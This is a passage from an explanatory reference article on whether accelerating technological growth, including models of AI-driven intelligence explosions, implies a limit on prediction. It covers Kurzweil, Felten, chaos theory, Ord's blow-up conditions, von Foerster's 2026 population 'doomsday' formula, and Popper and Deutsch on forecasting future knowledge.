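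Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but said that nobody can extend a line this way when the time axis is logarithmic. He was right, and the chart is also a poor example of Kelly's point. If each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present, their frequency grows faster than exponentially, and they pile up at the present only because the person drawing the chart put zero there. One version of the chart used 28 milestones compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, writes that the exponential trend implied five new milestones by then and that none had appeared.

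### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives Kurzweil's reasons for expecting the growth to continue. He argues that evolution uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next, so its pace increases exponentially, and that technology continues the same process. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fast and levels off. When one method is exhausted, another takes over, and the S-curves together form a continuing exponential. Success also attracts money, which raises the rate of exponential growth.

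As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil's model has two main variables, the power of computers per dollar and the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, so each grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, which also grows exponentially, and this produces what he calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints, which Sandberg repeats, is not quite right, because it makes the growth rate rise linearly while his equations make it rise exponentially.) In the formula he fitted to the data, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900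 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100. This growth is faster than exponential, but computing power remains finite at every date, and Kurzweil writes that from a mathematical perspective there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

In the essay, Kurzweil writes that progress will ultimately become so fast that it will "rupture our ability to follow ...", which is in tension with his use of the curve to make dated forecasts. He predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 and of all human brains by about 2049, and that one cent will buy the same amount as all human brains by about 2059. The last two dates are later than 2045, when he expects humans and computers to merge.

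He was also confident about the dates, with some reason. Faster growth makes this kind of question easier to forecast, because an error in the estimated quantity shifts the date less. His estimate of the brain's computing power might be wrong by orders of magnitude, but by his formula, an estimate that is a hundred times too low makes the 2023 date only about six years too early.

Kurzweil's account of the internet supports the same conclusion. On a chart with ordinary axes, the number of connected computers seems to explode from nothing in the mid-1990s. On a logarithmic chart the same numbers form a steady line, and he calls the explosion "perfectly predictable". The people it surprised had extended a straight line, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. Exponential growth reduces how far ahead they can predict, but they can predict further if they learn to project growth by a constant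 factor rather than a constant amount.

Kurzweil thought people could still make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and that only unenhanced humans would experience it as a rupture. In his reply to Kelly, he argued that prediction is difficult because the same proportional growth can have very different consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes looks identical on a logarithmic chart, but it changed the world.

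This is a good answer to Kelly, but the special point now depends on two facts from outside the curve, the number of people and the share of them who have to be online before daily life changes. Such thresholds exist, and the curve helps forecast when a technology will reach them. A network that doubles every year, for example, needs ten years to grow from 80,000 nodes to 80 million. But nobody could predict from the curve what people would do with the network once they had it.

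### Felten's and Tyler's criticisms

In his blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued mainly that exponential growth is ordinary. A bank account that pays 1 percent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23. He thought computing capacity stood out only for its growth rate, which he put at 60 percent a year. A literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, and he knew of no theoretical reason to expect that.

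Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than that over the long run. If he is right, the first premise of the singularity argument should assume faster-than-exponential growth, but an exponential curve still has no singular point.

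The main example in Felten's second post, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), is the progress of computer chess since the 1980s. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly. Felten found it plausible that designing machines has similar diminishing returns. If a self-improving machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, it grows only slightly faster than linearly.

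The chess example is less decisive than it looks because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten every decade, so its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. Anyone who argues from the shape of a curve that judgement breaks down has to explain why that measure is the right one.

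In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler also argues that all parts of an exponential are much alike. He attributes the limits on prediction to chaos, in which small uncertainties about the present grow into large ones about the future. Some things become unpredictable within seconds, while others remain predictable for billions of years, so prediction does not break down at any particular date.

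Tyler's description fits a moving horizon, with a different length for each subject. He also says that it has always been hard to look far ahead and no doubt always will be. But a defender of the singularity could accept everything Felten and Tyler say about the curve and still argue that the horizon gets shorter as technology accelerates, or that growth overwhelms people in some other way.

### Change that outruns people

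Suppose people can cope with only a certain amount of change per year. Kurzweil asks whether there is a point at which humans cannot think fast enough to keep up and answers that for unenhanced humans there clearly is. If change per year doubles every five years, and people can cope with eight times today's amount, they will reach their limit after three doublings, or 15 years. If they can cope with sixteen times today's amount, it will take 20 years. In general:

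years left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ today's pace)

| Limit, as a multiple of today's pace | Years left if the pace doubles every 5 years | Years left if it doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

Exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so this argument produces a date. But the date depends on the limit, which proponents rarely state. If the pace doubles every five years, someone who says that people have 15 years left has assumed a limit of eight times today's pace, perhaps without realizing it. A rough estimate of the limit would be enough, since an error of a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time, but Kurzweil does not give one.

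It is also unclear how to measure change. Kevin Kenny, who commented on Felten's first post, argued that people mostly perceive change in proportion to what they already have. A tabulating machine that did 100 operations a second transformed offices where clerks had needed a minute per entry, but nobody notices another 100 operations a second on a machine that does billions. If the burden on people is the percentage change per year, exponential growth keeps it constant and the limit never arrives. But the burden could well rise if it depends on how many new products, rules and skills people have to learn.

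People's capacity may grow too. If it doubles every ten years while the pace of change doubles every five, a limit that starts at eight times today's pace is 30 years away instead of 15. If capacity also doubles every five years, people never reach the limit. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and become much smarter, so his view implies that the limit is not fixed.

Even if people do reach the limit, at first they only fail to react in time. Their forecasts get worse only if they fall so far behind that they no longer know what is happening now.

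### Growth rates that nobody knows exactly

A small disagreement about a growth rate compounds. Suppose two forecasters agree that computing power will grow exponentially, but one expects 30 percent a year and the other 50 percent.

| Years ahead | Growth at 30% | Growth at 50% | Ratio between the forecasts | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14-fold | 58-fold | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 190-fold | 3,325-fold | 17 | 4 |

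The ratio between the forecasts grows exponentially, while the difference in doublings grows linearly. Which of them matters depends on the question. After 20 years the forecasts differ 17-fold, or by about four doublings. A power company that has to supply the computers with electricity cannot plan around a 17-fold difference. For a chess programmer whose program gains about the same number of rating points with each doubling, the difference is only about four of those gains. The forecasts also differ in timing, with one reaching a thousandfold increase after 17 years and the other after 26.

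Forecasts diverge because they assume different growth rates, regardless of how fast the growth is. Two forecasters who expect 50 and 51 percent a year differ by only 14 percent after 20 years, although the quantity has grown more than 3,000-fold. If they expect zero and 10 percent, they differ almost sevenfold. Fast growth at a well-known rate is therefore easier to predict than slow growth at an unknown one. Anyone who claims that growth makes forecasts fail has to say how well forecasters know the rate, which their past record can show.

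Unlike a mistake about the growth rate, a mistake about the starting level stays the same size in percentage terms. If the growth rate is right and today's figure is 1 percent too high, the forecast will be 1 percent too high in every later year.

It is harder to know when the growth will stop. Kenny pointed out that many processes look exponential when they really follow an S-curve, and that the turning point is nearly impossible to predict until it is close. This is because the standard S-curve, the logistic, falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the curve is only 5 percent below the exponential, a gap that imprecise data would easily hide. The turning point, at half the ceiling, is then just over four doubling times away. A forecaster who takes the curve for an exponential and extends it by ten doublings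 from there will overshoot more than fiftyfold. This is a serious failure of prediction, but people would see less change than they expected, whereas in a runaway they would see more.

None of these uncertainties creates a fixed limit on prediction. In ten years, forecasters will measure the new level, revise their growth rates and forecast again from there.

### Errors that grow by themselves

In some systems, a tiny error about the present grows into a huge error in the forecast, even if the forecaster knows the rules exactly. In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for situations in which an influence too small to notice has enormous results. Examples of such influences are the spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". On a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible deviation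 decides which valley we go down into, so prediction becomes impossible.

Maxwell's singular points have little in common with a technological singularity, because they occur throughout nature and history whether or not technology is advancing. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a more recent example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how.

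The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered how regular this growth of errors can be. In 1961 he repeated part of a computer weather simulation by typing in numbers from a printout. The printout showed only three of the six decimal places the computer had stored, so 0.506127 became 0.506. He later recalled that the difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and that they lost all resemblance during the second month. The simulation's rules involved no chance. Scientists call this behaviour deterministic chaos, and the philosopher Theodor Leiber considers its consequences for prediction and computability its most important lesson about knowledge.

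The length of the prediction horizon in such a system follows from a short calculation. If errors grow at a constant rate r, then after t years

error = initial error × e^(rt)

where e is about 2.718. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

horizon = ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error) ÷ r

Suppose errors about some part of the economy double every two years, so that r is 0.347 per year. If we know the present to within 1 percent and can tolerate an error of 100 percent, the horizon is ln(100) ÷ 0.347, or 13.3 years. The formula also fits Lorenz's numbers: his rounding error of about 0.025 percent, doubling every four days, takes twelve doublings, or 48 days, to reach 100 percent.

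Measuring the present ten times as precisely, to within 0.1 percent, lengthens the horizon by only 6.6 years, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. If people fell so far behind events that they knew the present only to within 10 percent, their horizon would shrink from 13.3 years to 6.6. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also says that, for many kinds of prediction, forecasting further ahead requires exponentially more measurement, but it adds that even if such limits are real, humans are not necessarily anywhere near them.

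Lorenz later argued that the smallest errors in the atmosphere double fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Detailed weather forecasts may therefore never reach much beyond two weeks. Forecasters start from fresh measurements each day, however, so this limit moves forward with the date. The horizon of 13.3 years moves in the same way. The blog post *The event horizon is near* suggests a similar picture for Kurzweil's singularity, since the horizon of a black hole always appears to be further down to an observer falling in.

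Exponential growth in technology does not imply exponential growth in prediction errors, though the two are easy to confuse. Computing power grows exponentially, but a 1 percent error in estimating its present level stays at 1 percent in later forecasts. Errors in weather forecasts grow exponentially even though the weather itself does not grow.

Sandberg's survey contains one model that bears on the connection, which Kay Hamacher published in 2006. It describes a market in rounds. The quantity on sale determines the price through demand, and producers look at that price to decide how much to make for the next round:

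- new price = D(current quantity), where D is the demand curve
- new quantity = S⁻¹(new price), the quantity at which the supply curve S reaches that price

Depending on the shapes of the curves, the market settles down, cycles or behaves chaotically. In the chaotic case, errors about its present state grow exponentially, so there is a prediction horizon. According to Sandberg, a prediction horizon became more likely when Hamacher varied the model to mimic new products replacing old ones.

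This gives some support for a link between technological change and unpredictability, but it depends on unusual supply or demand curves. If buyers always want less as the price rises and sellers always offer more, the market can settle, swing between two levels or diverge, but it can't become chaotic. Chaos requires at least one of the curves to bend back on itself. The model also contains no long-run growth, so it doesn't support the claim that the prediction horizon gets shorter over time.

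### If errors grow faster as technology speeds up

A defender needs another premise to get from growth to a shrinking horizon, namely that errors grow faster as technology changes faster. Hamacher's market suggests how this might happen. Errors there grow by a certain factor in each round, so if technology cuts the length of a round from a year to six months, they grow twice as fast per year. The horizon then covers the same number of rounds in half the time.

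The following derivation is this reference's own. Let r be the error growth rate now, and suppose it rises in step with the pace of technology, which grows at a constant rate g. In t years the error growth rate will be r × e^(gt). Let L be the log ratio from the earlier formula, ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error). The horizon H is the time it takes for the accumulated error growth, the area under the rising rate, to reach L:

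(r/g) × (e^(gH) − 1) = L

Solving for H gives

H = (1/g) × ln(1 + gL/r)

When g is close to zero, this reduces to the earlier formula, L/r. The table below is for a case where errors double every two years at first and the pace doubles every decade, so g is 0.069. Forecasters in this case always know the present to within 1 percent and tolerate an error of 100 percent.

| Years from now | Time for errors to double | Horizon | Last year the forecasters can see |
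|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 9.4 years | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1 year | 5.5 years | 15.5 |
| 20 | 6 months | 3.0 years | 23.0 |
| 30 | 3 months | 1.6 years | 31.6 |
| 60 | 11 days | 0.2 years | 60.2 |

The prediction horizon is shorter than 13.3 years even at the start, because errors grow faster as the forecast goes on. After 60 years it is about two and a half months, which would make it hard to plan a power station or a university degree. People living through this might well call it a wall, and it is the strongest effect exponential growth can have in this model.

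But the horizon never reaches zero, so there is no fixed limit. It could reach zero by a particular date only if the pace of change became infinite by then, which exponential growth does not allow. If we measure the horizon by the amount of change instead of in years, it stays constant. Forecasters can always see ahead by as much change as 13.3 years would bring at today's pace, but that much change takes less and less time.

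Better measurement would slow the decline but not stop it. If forecasters halved their initial error every two years, the horizon would be 4.6 years instead of 1.6 after 30 years, and 1.1 years instead of 0.2 after 60 years. If the error growth rate stayed constant, the same progress in measurement would lengthen the horizon by a year every year. So whether growth harms prediction depends mainly on whether errors grow faster as technology speeds up.

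The sociologist Hartmut Rosa holds something close to this premise. In *Social Acceleration*, he describes a "shrinking of the present", meaning that past experience remains a reliable guide to the future for less and less time. This is nearly the same as a shrinking prediction horizon. But in *What is Social Acceleration*, he also distinguishes the deliberate speeding-up of processes such as transport and computing from faster change in jobs, families and political preferences. Charts of computer hardware show only the deliberate kind. The premise also requires errors in predictions about society to grow faster, which could happen if people copy each other's decisions more quickly or replace products more often.

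Technology can also help correct errors before they have further effects. A thermostat compensates for a wrong forecast of tomorrow's temperature before it matters, and a shop that tracks its sales every hour can correct a bad order before it leads to another. Some errors develop over timescales that faster computers do not change. Children take about two decades to grow up, and many countries hold elections at fixed intervals. If the premise holds for electronics but not for population, a chip maker's prediction horizon will shrink while a demographer's stays the same.

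## Growth that is faster than exponential

The infinite pace of change that a fixed limit requires does occur, at least on paper, in some kinds of growth faster than exponential. Most models of them start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly the gain depends on the current size of A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) goes through the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth is linear if r is 0 and exponential if r is 1. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain, and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

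To find that date, move everything that contains A to one side of the equation and add up the changes from the starting value A₀. For any r other than 1, this gives

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt

When r is above 1, the left side falls towards zero as A grows. The right side reaches zero at

T = A₀^(1−r) ÷ ((r − 1)k)

and A is infinite there. Take r = 2 and k = 0.05 a year, with A = 1 at the start. Then T is 20 years, and the solution simplifies to A = 20/(20 − t). This is the hyperbolic quantity from the table of three kinds of growth, which reached 2 in year 10 and was infinite in year 20. Its growth rate is 5 percent a year at the start, 10 percent in year 10 and 100 percent in year 19.

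Other exponents, with the same k and the same start, give very different dates:

| r | A in year 20 | Year in which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | never |
| 1 | 2.7 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 40 |
| 2 | infinite | 20 |

After 20 years, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by only about 5 percent, but the curve for r = 1.1 becomes infinite in year 200 and the curve for r = 1 never does. If we know r only roughly, we can therefore say very little about when the curve will become infinite, if it ever does.

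Recent models of AI have this problem. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do all the research on improving it. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, but new ideas also get harder to find. In the version Ord describes, r is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency therefore becomes infinite if λ is larger than β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration. With these values, if efficiency at first grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, it becomes infinite after about 17 months. But the paper cites a 90 percent interval for λ/β that runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Efficiency becomes infinite after about six months if the ratio is 2.09, and never does if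 the ratio is below 1.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in 1985. In the simple form that Ord retells, computing speeds double every two years until AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling after that still takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

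2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The fuller model, which Sandberg sets out, also includes money. The research community consists of a fixed number of humans and a growing number of machines. It grows faster when people spend more on AI and when a dollar buys more computing power. A larger community, in turn, makes computing power per dollar double faster. Suppose this doubling takes four years at the start. At the highest of three spending levels, the size of the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as at the highest level. These times are counted from the point when machines come close to human ability, and the model does not predict when that will happen.

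The roboticist Hans Moravec based his equations on Vinge's essay. He assumed that computer speed grows exponentially with the world's knowledge. If humans add to that knowledge at a steady rate, the result is ordinary exponential growth in speed. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and speed follows the r = 2 curve to infinity. When he let both humans and computers contribute, speed stayed close to the ordinary exponential for a long time. If speeds would otherwise double every two years, the combined curve is only about 5 percent above the exponential nine years before it becomes infinite.

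Moravec came to think that his model made knowledge too powerful, so he tried weaker assumptions. Under many of them, but not all, knowledge still became infinite in a finite time. If knowledge X grows at the rate X(1 + log X), it rises extremely fast but remains finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended the version that remains finite. He argued that the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value for n users is proportional to n log n. He also considered infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because a model can be useful without holding forever. As Sandberg points out, growth may closely follow a curve that goes to infinity for a long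 time and leave it before that point.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The most famous date to come out of such a curve concerned the number of people on Earth. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula to them:

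N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 percent. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains that, according to the paper, humans have an advantage over bacteria because we can think. A larger population that communicates well can better protect itself against nature, so its growth rate rises with its size. In the fitted formula, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which makes r about 2.01. The economist Michael Kremer reached a similar equation in 1993 by assuming that more people produce more ideas and that better technology supports more people.

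The choice of 13 November was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Cohen also said that von Foerster's paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

The paper also worked out how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years of the date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The paper put its own margin of error at about 10 years. So in this model, forecasts of the critical date become more accurate as it approaches.

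The table compares the formula with rounded mid-year estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

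For about three decades, the real population was ahead of the formula's prediction. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says this was still true in 1994. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000, but Sandberg writes that the population stopped fitting it in 1970.

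The dates differ because the growth rate fell below the formula's rate long before the total fell below the formula's total. World population grew fastest in the late 1960s, at about 2 percent a year, while the formula required the rate to keep rising. In 1987 the formula implied growth of 2.5 percent a year, but actual growth was about 1.8 percent. The total was still above the formula's only because it had started higher and had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed the failure for about twenty years.

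Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not account for people choosing to have fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* gives a different reason, that the model leaves out limits on resources. Cohen's explanation fits the events better, since birth rates fell while the food supply grew. It is a fair criticism of the equation but less fair to von Foerster's paper, which called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to reduce the average family to just over two children. The world average is now close to that.

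Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some such limit to act before 2026. The original paper does treat the date playfully, but it also says that a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, so it reads more like a warning than a confident expectation.

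The historian Alan MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the paper had been a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world. It attracted attention again as the date approached. The BBC asked Hart for her opinion the day before. On the day, Newsweek quoted MacEachern, who did not think the authors had believed that humanity would end. Newsweek also noted that people in many countries now worry about low birth rates and shrinking workforces.

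### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, everything faster than exponential growth becomes infinite at some date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Each small step up takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed, so the time needed to reach infinity is

T = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

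Ord's "blow-up condition" is that this total is finite. If it is, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that A rises without limit as a particular date approaches. Otherwise, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

His main example of the second case is f(A) = A log A, nearly the same equation that Kurzweil preferred. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A is 2 at the start and time is in years, A is about 1.1 million after three years and a 45-digit number after five. With f(A) = A(log A)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum is finite, so A has a vertical asymptote.

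Ord admits that few functions lie between the exponential and the curves that become infinite in a finite time. He thinks a growth rate of A log A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes a little more productive as their number grows. But duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily slow growth to below this range.

The choice of scale matters less here than it did for chess ratings, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

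### The time one round takes

The equations so far describe improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But real feedback happens in rounds. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In AI development, it may be months or years.

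If every round takes the same time, A cannot become infinite by any date, no matter how much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many parts. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on shrink fast enough to meet this condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on do not.

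Ord proves that there is an asymptote if and only if the rounds meet this condition and the gains add up without limit. The gains can be small. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, A becomes infinite. If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, A becomes enormous but never infinite, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. Doubling times that shrink towards zero therefore don't guarantee an asymptote, because they can result from ever larger gains in rounds of constant length.

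Two other papers support parts of this. In Li and colleagues' models, including one with random improvements, any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research prevents A from becoming infinite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation shorter, and that checking improvements may require more resources over time.

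A minimum generation time can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The times of infinitely many generations then add up to five years. If no generation can take less than a week, the shortening stops after 18 generations, about a month before the five years are up. If each generation doubles A, growth is exponential from then on, with a doubling time of one week. A multiplies by more than a million billion in the following year, but it has no asymptote.

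Ord considers a minimum length for each round very likely. A new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades to design, and better methods for training a model can take months. Software that steers a model can be rewritten in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. His preferred scenario starts with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off at some ceiling. He warns that this could still be dangerous, because even if AI made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

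The argument is convincing as mathematics, and anyone who predicts an asymptote now has to explain how the generation time could fall towards zero. No known physical process would allow that. But the argument rules out only a literal infinity. Before the minimum generation time is reached, the two kinds of growth may look the same to people living through them.

### What an asymptote means for judgement

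An asymptote marks the latest date by which the equation must stop describing the world, though the equation may fail earlier. This is a breakdown of a model, the first of the four kinds of failure distinguished earlier, and it does not imply that forecasting breaks down too. Von Foerster's formula gives no population for 14 November 2026, but anyone who knows the previous day's figure can predict that day's almost exactly.

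A quantity can also become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes. A system that gets 99 percent of tasks right completes about 100 tasks per mistake, and one that gets 99.9 percent right completes about 1,000. At 100 percent the number is infinite, although the system has only gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, where the first published equations gave an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

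Forecasts of an asymptote's date may even improve as it approaches. In the random model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at unpredictable moments, but more often as capability rises. They assume that each improvement doubles capability and that the forecaster knows all the constants. The expected time left is then always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90 percent of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times it. This range therefore narrows in proportion to the doubling time. It is 10 to 32 months when capability doubles every 4.5 months, and two to seven months when it doubles every month.

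In the same model, a response that takes twelve months must start while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time. In the example that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, it is already too late to start such a response, even though people can forecast the date reasonably well.

To get a fixed limit on prediction, a defender needs the premise from the exponential case, that errors grow faster as change speeds up. The following derivation is this reference's own. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to 1/(T − t), so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. Suppose the error growth rate rises in the same way and equals a/(T − t), where a is a constant. With the log ratio L and the horizon H defined as before:

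a × ln((T − t) ÷ (T − t − H)) = L

Solving for H gives

H = (T − t) × (1 − e^(−L/a))

The horizon is a fixed share of the time left, so it reaches zero at T. Suppose errors double every two years when 20 years remain, which makes a about 6.9. Let L be ln(100), as in the earlier examples.

| Years left until T | Time for errors to double | Horizon | Last year the forecasters can see |
|---|---|---|---|
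| 20 | 2 years | 9.7 years | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1 year | 4.9 years | 14.9 |
| 2 | 10 weeks | 1.0 years | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 4 days | 18 days | 19.95 |

The forecasters can always predict a little less than halfway from the present to year 20. Better measurement would let them predict further, but never past year 20. If they knew the present to within 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, they could predict 74 percent of the way.

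Of the growth curves considered here, only those with an asymptote can bring the horizon to zero. If the error growth rate rises in step with the growth rate of A, it stays finite at every date on an exponential or double-exponential curve, so the horizon stays above zero. Even an error growth rate that becomes infinite at T may not be enough. If it rose only in proportion to 1/√(T − t), the total error growth up to T would be finite, and forecasters close enough to T could predict beyond it.

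The fixed limit also disappears if generations have a minimum length. In the earlier example, generations shorten from a year to a week. If errors double in each generation, an error of 1 percent takes 6.6 generations to reach 100 percent. This gives a prediction horizon of about 3.9 years at the start and about six and a half weeks once generations take a week. While generations stay that length, the limit would remain about six and a half weeks ahead of the current date, though planning would be very difficult.

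## Reasons for unpredictability that do not depend on growth

Two well-known arguments for a limit on prediction do not rely on a growth curve. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot know future discoveries in advance, and so cannot predict the history that depends on them. Vinge argued that people cannot predict minds greater than their own. Either argument could be right even if technology advanced slowly.

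### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that the social sciences should discover laws of history and use them to foretell its course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he gave a refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
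3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because we cannot anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. One man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel, and another asks him what a wheel is. By describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the first man invents the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention.

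Popper also argued, more formally, that a machine cannot forecast its own future results in every detail, because it would have to go through the same work to get them and would finish too late for the answer to count as a forecast. He extended this to a whole society by treating its scientists as one large predictor. The argument does not apply to an outside observer. A more advanced civilisation watching us might know what we will discover next, as a teacher knows which theorem the class will reach next term, but it could not foresee its own discoveries.

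The physicist David Deutsch develops the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they had no view of how likely either was. For this reason, he also rejects assigning probabilities to outcomes that depend on future knowledge. The astronomer Martin Rees had given civilisation about an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Deutsch regards this as prophecy, because survival depends on knowledge that people have yet to create.

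He gives the example of a colleague who told him in the 1970s that the world would run out of colour televisions, because their screens needed the rare element europium to produce red light. The supply of europium was limited, but manufacturers later switched to other kinds of display.

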